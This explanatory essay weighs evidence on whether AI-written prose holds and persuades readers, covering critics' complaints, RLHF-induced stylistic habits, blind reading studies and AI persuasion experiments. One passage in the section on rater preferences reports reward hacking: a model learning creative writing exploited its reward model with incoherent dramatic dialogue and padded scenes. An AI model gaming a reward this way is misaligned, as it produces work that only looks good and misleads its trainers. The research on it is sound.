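# Whether AI-generated prose can hold readers and persuade them, and whether persuasion matters more than expertise in knowledge work

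## The claim and what would count as evidence

Large language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on enormous amounts of human writing and offer them to the public as chat services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to draft letters, reports, advertisements and stories. The models also have considerable specialist knowledge of law, medicine, programming and other fields, so many people expect them to take over much knowledge work, meaning jobs such as consulting, engineering or law that deal mainly with information.

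One argument against that expectation concerns how the models write and has little to do with how much they know. It runs in four steps:

1. Language models write fluently.
2. Their prose does not hold readers' interest or persuade them as well as the prose of skilled humans does.
3. Many knowledge jobs depend more on persuading people than on knowing things.
4. So models with expert knowledge will not yet be able to do those jobs.

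The parts of this argument come from different people. Editors and essayists complain about the prose, and managers describe the jobs.

An example helps to distinguish the terms. Suppose an engineer at a water company writes a two-page memo recommending a new pump before winter. The calculations are right and the sentences are clear. The head of operations reads one paragraph, thinks it seems sensible, turns to another email and never comes back to the memo, and in January the old pump fails.

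The engineer has *expertise*, which here means knowledge and trained skill that let a person get a task in some field right. The memo has *fluency*: its prose is grammatical, clear, well ordered and easy to read, and a text can have all of that and still bore people. What the memo failed to do was *hold attention*, that is, get a person who is free to stop to go on reading. Behaviour is the test of this, for instance the time people spend on a text or the number of pages they finish. Nor did the memo achieve *persuasion*, which means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force or orders. (Had the engineer been the boss, a one-line instruction would have got the pump replaced and persuaded nobody.)

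*Taste* is harder to define. Here it means the ability to judge which of several competent versions is better and to notice worn-out devices, such as opening a memo with a remark about today's fast-changing world. *Confessions of an AI Editor* (Isha, 2026) describes a literary start-up whose founder regarded "the taste of selection" as the only virtue an editor needs and everything else as a chore. If the founder was right, a model could produce twenty versions of the pump memo and a person with taste would only have to pick one.

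### Who holds the view and who doubts it

The editor Eve Fairbanks, quoted in *The LLM Style* on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, thinks people who use AI to flesh out their ideas lose the thinking that writing forces on them. She finds AI text almost impossible to edit because the tone, word choices, structure, argument and facts are all equally bad, so there is "nothing to leave intact, nowhere to begin."

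The editor Justis Mills makes a related case in *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* (2026), posted on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members write a lot about AI. He says that he stops reading when he notices the "LLM smell", much faster than he would over typos or broken English. He argues that clear prose used to be evidence of clear thinking, but a model will write clear prose around an idea that is "vague and stupid". Mills also describes asking Claude for a new abstract of an academic paper. When he then wrote his own from scratch, he noticed that the model had stressed unimportant things, which he had missed while skimming. This is some evidence against the start-up founder's view that choosing is enough.

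Another sceptic, Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*, extends the point to cases where the person supplies detailed notes and edits the result. Some people who build the models also have modest hopes for them as writers. According to Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman guessed that even GPT-7 might manage only the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem."

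The doubters mostly question whether these practised readers represent other readers. The blogger who quotes Fairbanks shares her frustration, but is not convinced that AI prose looks odd to people who spend little time working with text. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, considers it well established that non-experts are bad at identifying AI text and modestly prefer it. *This Essay is 10% AI Generated*, on the website of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggests that people who say they dislike AI writing may choose it anyway, though its author also dislikes it. *In Defense of Writing With an LLM* (Stafiniak, 2026), co-written with Claude, accepts the failures that Mills describes and defends a more careful way of working with a model.

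A reader who commented on Mills's post put the methodological objection best. People who believe AI writing is bad notice the bad examples but mistake the good ones for human work, so the good ones never change their minds. The commenter compared this to the old dispute over whether compressed music files sound worse, in which listeners who couldn't hear the compression assumed they were hearing the uncompressed file. Mills replied that he sees a lot of AI writing that is plainly bad without its writers noticing. That is a good reason to advise people against it, but it can't show how much good AI prose he has mistaken for human work.

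### What each step needs

Hardly anyone disputes that models write fluently. Even Fairbanks, who thinks their sentences make no sense beneath the surface, calls them grammatically perfect. Widespread grammatical errors or muddled sentences would refute the claim.

The claim that AI prose neither holds readers nor persuades them has two parts, and either could be true without the other. If AI prose fails to hold attention, readers who are free to leave should stop reading it sooner than they stop reading comparable human prose. If it fails to persuade, it should shift opinions and actions less. Both tests have to compare AI with skilled writers, because the claim allows that a model may beat members of the public recruited online. The form matters as well. A *one-off message* is a finished text that the reader cannot answer, like the pump memo, while in a *dialogue* the persuader replies to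 what the other person says. For dialogue, the evidence already goes against the sceptics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems moved people's opinions more than elite competitive debaters did. The dispute remains open for texts that people read alone and can put down.

Reading experiments can't settle whether knowledge jobs depend more on persuading than on knowing, because that is a question about work. If they do, then among people who know equally much, the better persuaders should do markedly better, and employers should look for them. The claim would be false if persuasion were a small part of most such jobs, or if people mainly followed whoever had a record of being right, since persuasion would then depend on expertise. The Star's *That meeting you hate may keep AI from stealing your job* (2026) has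 two examples that support the claim. One company used to fill its job interviews with coding questions, and now looks for candidates who can identify good ideas and seem capable of persuading colleagues to back them. Mark Ozaki, a director at the consulting firm KPMG, said that AI is devaluing specialist expertise and raising the value of people who cultivate relationships with clients. Two managers' impressions are weak evidence, and they concern what employers have begun to want now that AI does more of the technical work, rather than what the jobs have always involved.

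Even if everything before it is true, the conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that whoever supplies the knowledge must also do the persuading, but a firm could let a model do the analysis and keep one persuasive person where it used to employ five experts. The second is that persuasion at work resembles persuasion on a page, but Ozaki's ideal colleague has a "phone glued to their head", which good prose would not replace. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have a similar reservation about their own result, because their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the groups they tested.

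If knowledge jobs do consist largely of persuading, and models turn out to persuade better than people, the jobs that looked safest would be among the most exposed.

### Liking, reading on, changing one's mind and acting

Experiments on AI writing measure whether people like the prose, keep reading it, agree with it or act on it. These don't always occur together. For example, a head of operations might like the style of a memo recommending a new pump but stop after a paragraph. She might read to the end and disagree, or agree but do nothing because the budget meeting is in March. She might also order the pump to please a colleague, without believing that the company needs it.

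A *New York Times* quiz that asked readers to choose between short passages by AI and by well-known authors measured only which passages they liked. FlowingData, a blog about data and statistics, pointed out that such short passages don't require sustained coherence, so the result is weak evidence about long articles.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI that changes people's opinions also gets them to act. AI models talked in writing with British adults, for seven minutes on average, and tried to get them to sign a real petition. Compared with chatting to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the effects on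 support for a petition and on signing it were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Instructing a model to supply facts about the issue changed opinions most, but in the second study it raised signing least of eight strategies, by 16.2 points against 23.7 for the best. Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who did.

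Older research suggests that studies of opinions are a better guide to behaviour than the petition result implies. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared 22 kinds of variation in messages across 317 studies and found that a version that beat another on attitudes tended to have about the same advantage on intentions and behaviour. The petition result also rests on only fifteen combinations, so the data are compatible with a true correlation of about one half in either direction. The eight strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that there was little for opinions to predict. It seems fair to treat a change of opinion as some evidence about action, and weaker evidence when the action takes effort.

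Experiments are worst at measuring whether people keep reading, because researchers usually pay their participants. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them about £12 an hour. After being assigned to a group, only 4.0% dropped out of the first study and 2.9% out of the second. The researchers call this "a degree of captive attention". Such a design would miss a reader like Mills, who closes the page at the first sign of AI, because he would have read to the end to get paid.

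Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people see it as well as on how strongly it moves each of them. For example, in a hypothetical population of 1,000, a message that persuades 10% of its readers but is read by only 2% of people wins over two people. A message that persuades 3% of its readers and is read by 40% of people wins over twelve. An experiment that paid everyone to read the messages would rank the first one higher, even though the second wins over more people.

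Office readers fall somewhere between participants in a paid study and readers on the open web. The head of operations is paid partly to read memos, but she can still skim them.

### Reading the numbers

In a *blind comparison*, readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them. Suppose 100 people read two versions of the pump memo, one by the engineer and one by a model, and 56 prefer the model's. If they had no real preference, about 50 would. Suppose another 100 people read the same memos, knowing which is which, and 41 prefer the model's. The drop of 15 is the *label effect*, the change in readers' judgement of the same text when they learn its source. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports a similar pattern for fiction, with readers often rating the AI stories higher until they learned who had written them. The blind result measures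 how readers judge the prose, while the labelled result better predicts how the memo will fare in an office where everyone knows that the engineer uses ChatGPT. Even in a blind test, readers who know the habits of AI prose may recognise it.

Measuring persuasion takes a *control group*, people who get everything except the message in question. Say that 40% of the staff want a new pump. One group reads a memo arguing for one, and support rises to 52%. The control group reads a memo about parking, and support there rises to 43%, perhaps because a pump failed in the next town that week. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the groups, 9 percentage points, because 3 points of the first group's 12-point rise would have come anyway. Going from 43% to 52% is a relative increase of about 21 percent. Many studies instead ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100. The effect is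 then the difference between the two groups' average ratings, which could come from everybody moving a little or from a few people moving a lot.

These gaps can be partly due to chance. With 100 people in each group, a measured gap of 9 points would fit a true effect anywhere from about −5 to 23, a range called the 95% confidence interval. With 2,000 in each group, the range narrows to about 6 to 12. Comparing the model's memo with the parking memo shows whether it persuades at all, but testing the sceptics' claim requires comparing it with a memo by a skilled person. Timing also matters, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that most of the effect of their conversations had gone when they asked participants again five to ten months later.

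How far a result applies depends on the model's date and type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators, and that those that faced professional debaters could not match them as speakers. The models in their own experiments, from 2025 and 2026, beat champions in writing. So a failure in 2023 is weak evidence about a 2026 model, and weaker than a success would be. Readers change too, and Mills guesses that attentive people are learning to spot AI prose faster than it is losing its distinctive traits. It also matters whether the researchers used a model as sold or *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained it further on chosen texts, such as one author's books. A finding about the off-the-shelf version may not hold for the fine-tuned one, even in the same year.

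## A model-written story and what practised readers objected to

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman posted a short story on X and said that a new, unreleased OpenAI model had written it. The story was 1,184 words long, according to the Daily Dot (2025). The one-line prompt asked for "a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. The *Guardian* then printed the story under the title "A Machine-Shaped Hand" (Dini, 2025, *Literature Is Not a Vibe*).

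The narrator is a language model. A woman called Mila has lost a man called Kai, and she feeds the model his old messages so that it can answer her in his voice. Her visits become rarer and then stop. Along the way, the narrator admits that it invented both of them because somebody asked for a story.

Many readers liked the story. Ingram, in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, thought it was pretty good and reported that the novelist Jeanette Winterson had also praised it. *They Took MY Job?*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the story and collects reactions from people who follow AI closely. The writer Patrick McKenzie called it the first "genuinely moving meditation on grief and loss" he had read that a human hadn't written. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and has also written fiction, called it "obvious slop", full of "entropy, cliche, and meaninglessness".

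### Striking phrases tied to nothing

The blogger nostalgebraist explained in the essay "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" how both reactions could be sincere. Scott Alexander discussed the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. Nostalgebraist had been reading fiction by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it crammed with "eyeball kicks", a phrase from the poet Allen Ginsberg that here means flashy moves that catch the reader's attention at once.

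One common kind of image joins something abstract to something physical. The OpenAI narrator remarks, "I introduced absence and latency like characters who drink tea in empty kitchens." (Latency is the delay before a system responds.) The sentence has balance and a mood, but nobody drinks tea anywhere else in the story, and neither absence nor latency acts like a character. You could change them to memory and regret, and the tea to soup, without altering any later line. Kai dies on a Thursday, "that liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday", and although Mila's visits later fall on Thursdays, the taste has nothing to do with it. In under 1,200 words the narrator makes about ten comparisons with "like", two of them to stones.

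R1 wrote in much the same way. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, Justis Mills describes asking it for a story that a good flash-fiction magazine might accept. He got a woman whose shadow lies under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke". Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, noticed that models seemed to draw on twenty or thirty stock images, such as echoes, whispers, heartbeats and rivers, and that asking for another version produced the same material. The first such story may well impress a reader who doesn't know this, but by the tenth they will recognise the repetition.

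The criticism doesn't fit every line. McKenzie particularly admired "They don't tell you what they take." This plain sentence gets its force from the paragraph around it, in which engineers prune the narrator's parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and the narrator loses the knowledge that selenium tastes of rubber bands. The odd image is useful there because the narrator needs something to lose. Kai's marigolds, which he always planted too early, also return at the end. So the story has some of the connection that nostalgebraist found lacking in R1, along with a good deal of decoration. Rohit, an admirer whom Mowshowitz quotes, aptly says the paragraphs are as good as those in the best books but "unmoored", because a good book sets them in a larger world.

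Alexander turns nostalgebraist's complaint into a general account of bad taste. An artist finds an effect that is easy to produce and delights inexperienced audiences, and uses it until experienced audiences are sick of it. Pictures for toddlers have rainbow colours, sparkles and smiling animals for this reason. He thinks "It's not X, it's Y" is fine in moderation, but that models have overused it.

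Alexander's best example is a Kenyan essayist who complained that people mistook his prose for ChatGPT's. The essayist traced his style to a forty-minute school composition exam that could decide a child's future. Pupils learned to open with a proverb and to use memorised "wow words" instead of plain ones such as "walked". Alexander thinks the same conditions produce AI style, with writers under great pressure to sound clever and markers whose own command of English is limited.

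He is less sure that the connoisseurs' taste should prevail. He likes ornamented buildings that sophisticated people consider vulgar, and he doubts that those people enjoy their austere buildings more than his daughter enjoys a song about a train. If he is right, an editor's weariness is poor evidence of how the public will react to its first AI story, though it may be decent evidence of how the public will feel after reading a few hundred.

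### From quick choices to a stale style

Alexander guesses that both models learned their habits from people's ratings. The process usually goes like this:

1. Developers train a model to continue text of every kind. The result is a *base model*, which can imitate many styles.
2. They show it examples of requests with suitable answers, so that it learns to respond. This is *instruction tuning*.
3. They pay people to compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
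4. They train a second program, a *reward model*, to predict those choices as a score.
5. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

Steps 3 to 5 are known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, though some developers skip the separate reward model. Stale phrasing could enter at step 3, when a rater reads two stories, perhaps quickly, and chooses one because of a phrase like "a democracy of ghosts". Nobody checks whether the last forty stories contained a similar phrase, because each comparison concerns one request.

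Step 5 can then turn a slight preference into a habit. Suppose raters choose stories with some device in 52.4% of comparisons, a preference few of them would know they had. A standard way of turning choices into scores gives those stories an advantage of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. Training balances the score against staying close to the earlier model, and in the ideal case it multiplies the odds that the device appears by e^(0.096/β), where a smaller β gives less weight to staying close. If the earlier model used the device in 1% of its stories, the share rises to about 2.6% with β at 0.1. With β at 0.02 it rises to about 55%, although the raters' preference is the same.

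The 52.4% figure comes from Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first compared a base version of Meta's Llama model with its finished version to find words that the later training had made more common. Use of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire, and had them choose between scientific abstracts of equal length that contained more or fewer of these words. Participants chose the abstracts with more of them 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a sign of quality. They discarded 158 participants for failing to follow instructions hidden in the middle of a text, which suggests that many people don't read closely for this kind of pay. However, participants rejected abstracts containing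 "nuanced" more often than they chose them, perhaps because they had already tired of the word. The results also may not apply to fiction, which is very different from scientific abstracts.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training led its models to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. One optional personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward meant to encourage that personality scored answers with creatures above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, and some of the model's own answers containing goblins ended up among the examples for later training. The case shows that a quirk in a reward can become a habit across a whole model. It leaves open whether ordinary raters' tastes contain such quirks, because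 OpenAI designed this reward to favour playfulness.

Some evidence suggests that reward models judge writing quality poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs of texts stripped of easy clues (grammatical errors, factual mistakes and differences in length). The usual type of reward model picked the text that people preferred only 52.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training with such a scorer can make a model's writing correct, but beyond that it reinforces whatever happens to raise the score.

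*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes some of the tricks a model used to score well while learning creative writing. The researchers added penalties for these tricks as they appeared. By step 10 they needed one for dialogue in which characters swap dramatic lines that contradict each other or mean nothing, giving "the illusion of depth without coherent meaning". By step 25 they needed another for stories that ran on through extra scenes and epilogues and outscored more focused stories in the same group. This is close to what nostalgebraist described, and here the pressure to score well is known to be the cause.

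Raters can't be the whole cause, though. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured how alike a model's answers were after each stage of training and found most of the sameness already there after instruction tuning, before preference training. They also tried to change the metaphors a model uses most. They added one example comparing time to a sandwich to about a thousand general examples, then asked the model for metaphors about time. It ignored the sandwich and compared time to a river in 48% of cases. It picked up the sandwich only when they repeated the example five to seven times. They conclude that the model's usual metaphors come from the original training on human text, and that later stages bring them out and strengthen them. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper about the "not X but Y" construction, suggests that preference training is the decisive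 source of that habit but acknowledges that the link is unsettled.

### How alike the stories are

Anyone can check nostalgebraist's remark about stock images by counting. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four current models write 20,000 stories from plain requests such as "Write a story." At least one word from the same list of eleven appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and a character named Elias in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

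One of the four models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look there for the source. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its later training contained any of the eleven words, but the share rose from 3.0% in the instruction-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the last stage. They speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving stories about lighthouse keepers. Their requests gave the models no direction, so the counts are weak evidence of what a careful user would get.

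The broadest claim of sameness has been disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and measured how close the answers were in meaning. When 25 of the models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the measurement. They argued that answers to the same question naturally resemble each other, and that between 20% and 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, either. But Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the river metaphor was common. Of the 750 new time metaphors they gathered from fifteen models, 80.5% contained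 a river and only 13.6% a weaver.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues in which plot elements kept recurring across model-written stories, while people rarely recreated one another's plots.

Newer models don't seem to differ more from one another. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 a standard creativity test, which asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. The average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, on a scale where 0 means the same. On everyday open-ended requests it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers took one answer per model for each request, so they could not measure how much a single model's answers vary.

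Even without their verbal tics, AI stories would still resemble one another in how they are told. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories, worked out a prompt for each and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then trained a classifier to tell human from AI stories using features of the storytelling but not the style. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The models' stories explained their themes and kept to one tidy plot line, while the human stories jumped about in time more and left the protagonist's choices morally less clear.

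Mowshowitz had objected to the same thing in the OpenAI story, which he described as "all subtext as text". The story's narrator tells readers they may feel cheated or relieved, then adds, "That tension is part of the design."

### Nothing to say

Jacob Falkovich thinks this attention to style misses the point. His essay "Slop Readers" (2026), on his blog Putanumonit, starts with a caterer's website that promises moments instead of food. He gave Claude a short prompt for a barbecue caterer and published the result unedited. It named the wood, the price of brisket per pound and the 500-gallon smoker, and said the caterer wouldn't do chicken. He found it slightly obnoxious but not disgusting. He thinks the usual AI prose is awful because the model has nothing it wants to tell anyone about grilled meat or grief, and that Altman had nothing to tell anyone about grief either.

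Falkovich agrees with Alexander about the graders. He compares them to teachers who mark compositions from a checklist of dramatic vocabulary and sophisticated constructions and never ask whether the essay stayed with them. But Falkovich and Alexander disagree about the remedy. If worn-out effects are the problem, a model that avoids them should write well. Falkovich reports that Claude avoids the known tics fairly well when given a list of them, but says it still has nothing to say. He would prefer a person who has something to say and, ideally, publishes the prompt.

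Falkovich's barbecue menu is awkward for his argument. If the prices and the smoker were in his prompt, then the person supplied the substance, as he says. If Claude made them up, then a model can appear to have something to say about meat. A real caterer couldn't use invented prices, however good they sound. The engineer with the failing pump has the opposite problem to Altman's, since she knows exactly what she wants to tell the head of operations. On Falkovich's account, a model could write her memo perfectly well if she told it everything, but on nostalgebraist's, her boss might still tire of the style by the fifth memo.

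The pseudonymous essayist Gwern thinks the fault can be fixed. *Generative AI mode collapse* blames preference training for the loss of variety, and *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* describes ways round it that need no new training. One is to have a model brainstorm many ideas, rank them and develop the best. Another is the "anti-example", in which Gwern asks a model to suggest edits to a passage. The suggestions push the passage towards the usual chatbot style, so Gwern reverses them to show the model what to avoid. A third is a style guide that the model extracts from one's own past work. In 2025 Gwern thought models had finally become good enough that one could pick good things out of what they wrote.

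The evidence for this is mostly Gwern's opinion of experiments Gwern ran, and in each of them a very practised reader makes the selections. Other results are mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, but *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study in which expert prompting changed which conventions appeared without reliably making the plots seem more diverse. William Eliot says on his website that he trained a small literary model on a low budget that writes more interesting prose and poetry than the big companies' models, but he won't release it, so nobody can check. The best-studied remedy is fine-tuning on one author's books, which *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared with the work of trained writers.

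### What the critics could not notice

The objection that the commenter on Mills's post raised applies to critics who recognise AI prose by its tics. If an editor receives 100 submissions written by models and spots only the 40 with tics such as serpents made of smoke, she will think every AI submission is bad, even if the other 60 are masterpieces. She may also mistake people's mannered prose for a machine's. The Kenyan essayist met readers who did that. So did Mowshowitz, who responded to the OpenAI story by posting some overwrought prose of his own on Twitter and enjoyed watching people hint that an AI had written it.

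The OpenAI story avoids this problem because Altman announced where it came from. He chose it to show off the model and didn't say how many others he had passed over, so it is probably better than the model's typical output. But every critic knew a model had written it, so the label effect may have counted against it. *They Took MY Job?* prints an argument that readers shown an obscure passage of Hemingway or Woolf without the name would disagree just as widely, since anyone can call any piece of writing florid or shallow. The OpenAI employee known as roon, who led the creative writing project, said he would have shared the line about the "democracy of ghosts" if he had seen it on Twitter. Yudkowsky accepted a challenge to write a better story from the same prompt, and roon preferred the model's, though he admitted he was hardly objective.

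Counting how often lighthouses appear in stories doesn't require a reader to judge the prose. Hamilton and Mimno, like Russell and colleagues, knew where every story came from before they measured anything, so they could not have counted well-disguised AI prose as human. The critics' complaint about repetition therefore holds up, at least for models that people prompt in ordinary ways. These counts don't show whether repetition spoils a story for someone who reads only one, since that reader won't meet a second character named Elias.

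The only report of a reader stopping comes from someone who knew AI had written the text. In *MFA vs. LLM*, the fiction writer behind the newsletter Counter Craft says he began the OpenAI story, found it uninteresting and moved on, returning only after a subscriber's email and some interesting commentary. But he also says his reflex is not to care about what AI produces, so he may have been inclined to stop before he started reading.

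## Short stories and passages judged blind by the public

Most people who come across an AI story haven't read hundreds of others. In *Bot or Not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested readers in roughly that position.

### One story per reader

Sears and Weisberg used six short stories, three by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote on similar themes. They gave each of 1,682 adults one story, telling half that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it. Everyone got a label, so the comparison wasn't quite blind, but the labels were often false, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label.

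Each participant read one of the six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The paper's abstract also describes participants reading "either a human-written or AI-generated story". Participants in two smaller experiments, not the main group, guessed who wrote the stories. Two press accounts get this wrong. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) says every participant read all six stories, and the novelist Dan Holloway, in *News Summary*, a bulletin for self-published authors, says the main group guessed who wrote their story.

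Each person in the main experiment read only one story, so they could compare it only with whatever fiction they remembered. Someone who reads six stories can compare them with each other, and might notice that three have something in common. Nobody in the main experiment chose an AI story over a human one, and the "preference" in the headlines is a gap between the average ratings of different groups of people.

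Participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher than human-written ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio. They rated the ChatGPT stories a further 3% higher when they believed that a person had written them. AI stories falsely labelled as human-written received the highest ratings, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also reports.

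Suppose human stories labelled as AI score 100 for quality. If the two effects simply add up, human stories labelled as human score 103, AI stories labelled as AI score 106, and AI stories labelled as human score 109. The AI stories would then stay about three points ahead even when all the labels are true. Accurate labels cut their lead by about half on quality and by a smaller share on engagement.

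None of these differences is large. If the human stories had averaged 5 on a seven-point scale, a 6% advantage would put the AI stories at 5.3, and many readers of a human story would still have enjoyed it more than many readers of a ChatGPT story enjoyed theirs. People who thought well of AI gave higher ratings to the stories labelled as AI than sceptics did.

The abstract identifies the model only as ChatGPT, which has run on models of very different ability. A version of the paper with 1,498 participants came out before the journal version, so the stories are probably much older than the headlines about them. If anything, this makes the result more impressive, because newer models should be able to do at least as well.

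Sears and Weisberg recruited another 905 people for the guessing experiments. Each read two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and tried to pick out the person's. About 39% got it right in one experiment and 52% in the other. The lower figure is worse than chance, though the abstract describes the results only as no better than chance. If about 450 people took part in each experiment and everyone had guessed at random, the share of right answers would nearly always have fallen between 45% and 55%. At 39%, the readers were noticing some difference between the stories and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Perhaps they assumed that the story they liked better was the human one.

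People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others. People who said they knew a lot about fiction did not, and Weisberg told Il Foglio that those who claimed a literary background were less accurate. Holloway finds this troubling because it suggests that perceptible differences exist and that people immersed in literature can't find them. But these participants were describing themselves, and someone who reads a novel a month may well claim to know about fiction. Mills and Fairbanks have a different sort of experience, since they edit other people's prose.

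### Three stories to stand for all human fiction

With only six stories, the result depends heavily on which six they were, because readers like some stories more than others, whoever writes them. Suppose the average ratings of different stories have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a seven-point scale. The average of three stories picked at random would then have a standard deviation of 0.5/√3, or about 0.29, and the gap between two such averages would have one of about 0.41. Two sets of three stories by equally good authors would differ by 0.3 points or more nearly half the time. If the standard deviation between stories were only 0.2, this would happen about 7% of the time.

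Recruiting more readers would help Sears and Weisberg measure more precisely how much people like the six stories in their study, but it wouldn't show how much people would like other stories.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues addressed this problem by using more stories, 100 by people and 100 by AI. Each of their 380 readers read one story chosen at random. Among other reactions, they used a questionnaire to measure *narrative transportation*, the feeling of being absorbed in a story. Readers found the AI stories less absorbing than the human ones, but no less novel or entertaining. Students, not professional writers, wrote the human stories.

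This contradicts the Villanova result on absorption. The design with 200 stories is clearly better for comparing AI stories with human stories in general. But with fewer than two readers per story, it can't show much about any single story, and its 380 readers leave more room for chance than 1,682 do.

The studies may also disagree because the models improved. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that readers judged stories by the latest version of ChatGPT nearly as good as those by human authors, but less engaging. Villanova's readers found ChatGPT's stories more engaging than the human ones, which fits a gradual improvement. But the human stories also differed between studies, so it's hard to tell how much of the change comes from better models and how much from the choice of human stories.

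In an informal test, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) posted eight very short stories on his blog, four by ChatGPT and four by established authors, and asked readers to rate each one and guess where it came from. The stories were about 350 words each and 964 people voted, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and the top-rated story was one of them. Readers' guesses were about as accurate as chance. Lawrence also asked the contributing authors to take the test, but only one had replied when he wrote up the results. That author made five guesses, got four wrong and picked two AI stories as favourites. ChatGPT, in a fresh session, also did poorly at recognising its own stories.

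Lawrence warns that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous. The voters were self-selected, and eight stories is only slightly more than six. Stories this short also give an established novelist little chance to use the skills a novel needs. But people who read a fantasy author's blog presumably read fantasy and care about books.

Lawrence points out that someone guessing at random has about a 15% chance of getting at least six out of eight right. Among 964 voters, that would be about 140 people, each of whom could reasonably believe they can recognize AI prose.

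### The newspaper quiz

On 9 March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson that asked readers to choose between a human passage and an AI passage in each of five pairs. More than 86,000 people took it, and 54% preferred the AI's writing. The human authors included Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Carl Sagan. According to John Tures's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, Roose and Thompson made the pairs by asking the AI to choose an existing piece of strong writing and then write "its own version using its own voice."

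This procedure helped the model a good deal. McCarthy or Le Guin had already decided what the passage should be about and what was worth noticing in it, so Falkovich's complaint that models have nothing to say hardly applies. The quiz tests how well the model rephrases, as if the engineer in the pump memo example had written a good memo and a model had reworded it.

The extracts also favor the model over a novelist. A paragraph in the middle of a novel may have to prepare for an event fifty pages later or sound like one character rather than another, and a quiz can't show how well it does this. The model's paragraph only had to look good by itself. Rohit called the OpenAI story's paragraphs "unmoored", but the quiz also took the human paragraphs out of their context.

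With 86,000 people, the margin of error is about a third of a percentage point, so the AI's lead among those who took the quiz is not due to chance in who answered. But there were only five pairs, and the overall figure of 54% could average out large differences between them. For example, if the AI won 65% of choices in three pairs and 37.5% in the other two, the average would be 54%, and replacing one of the first three with a pair like the last two would have put the humans ahead.

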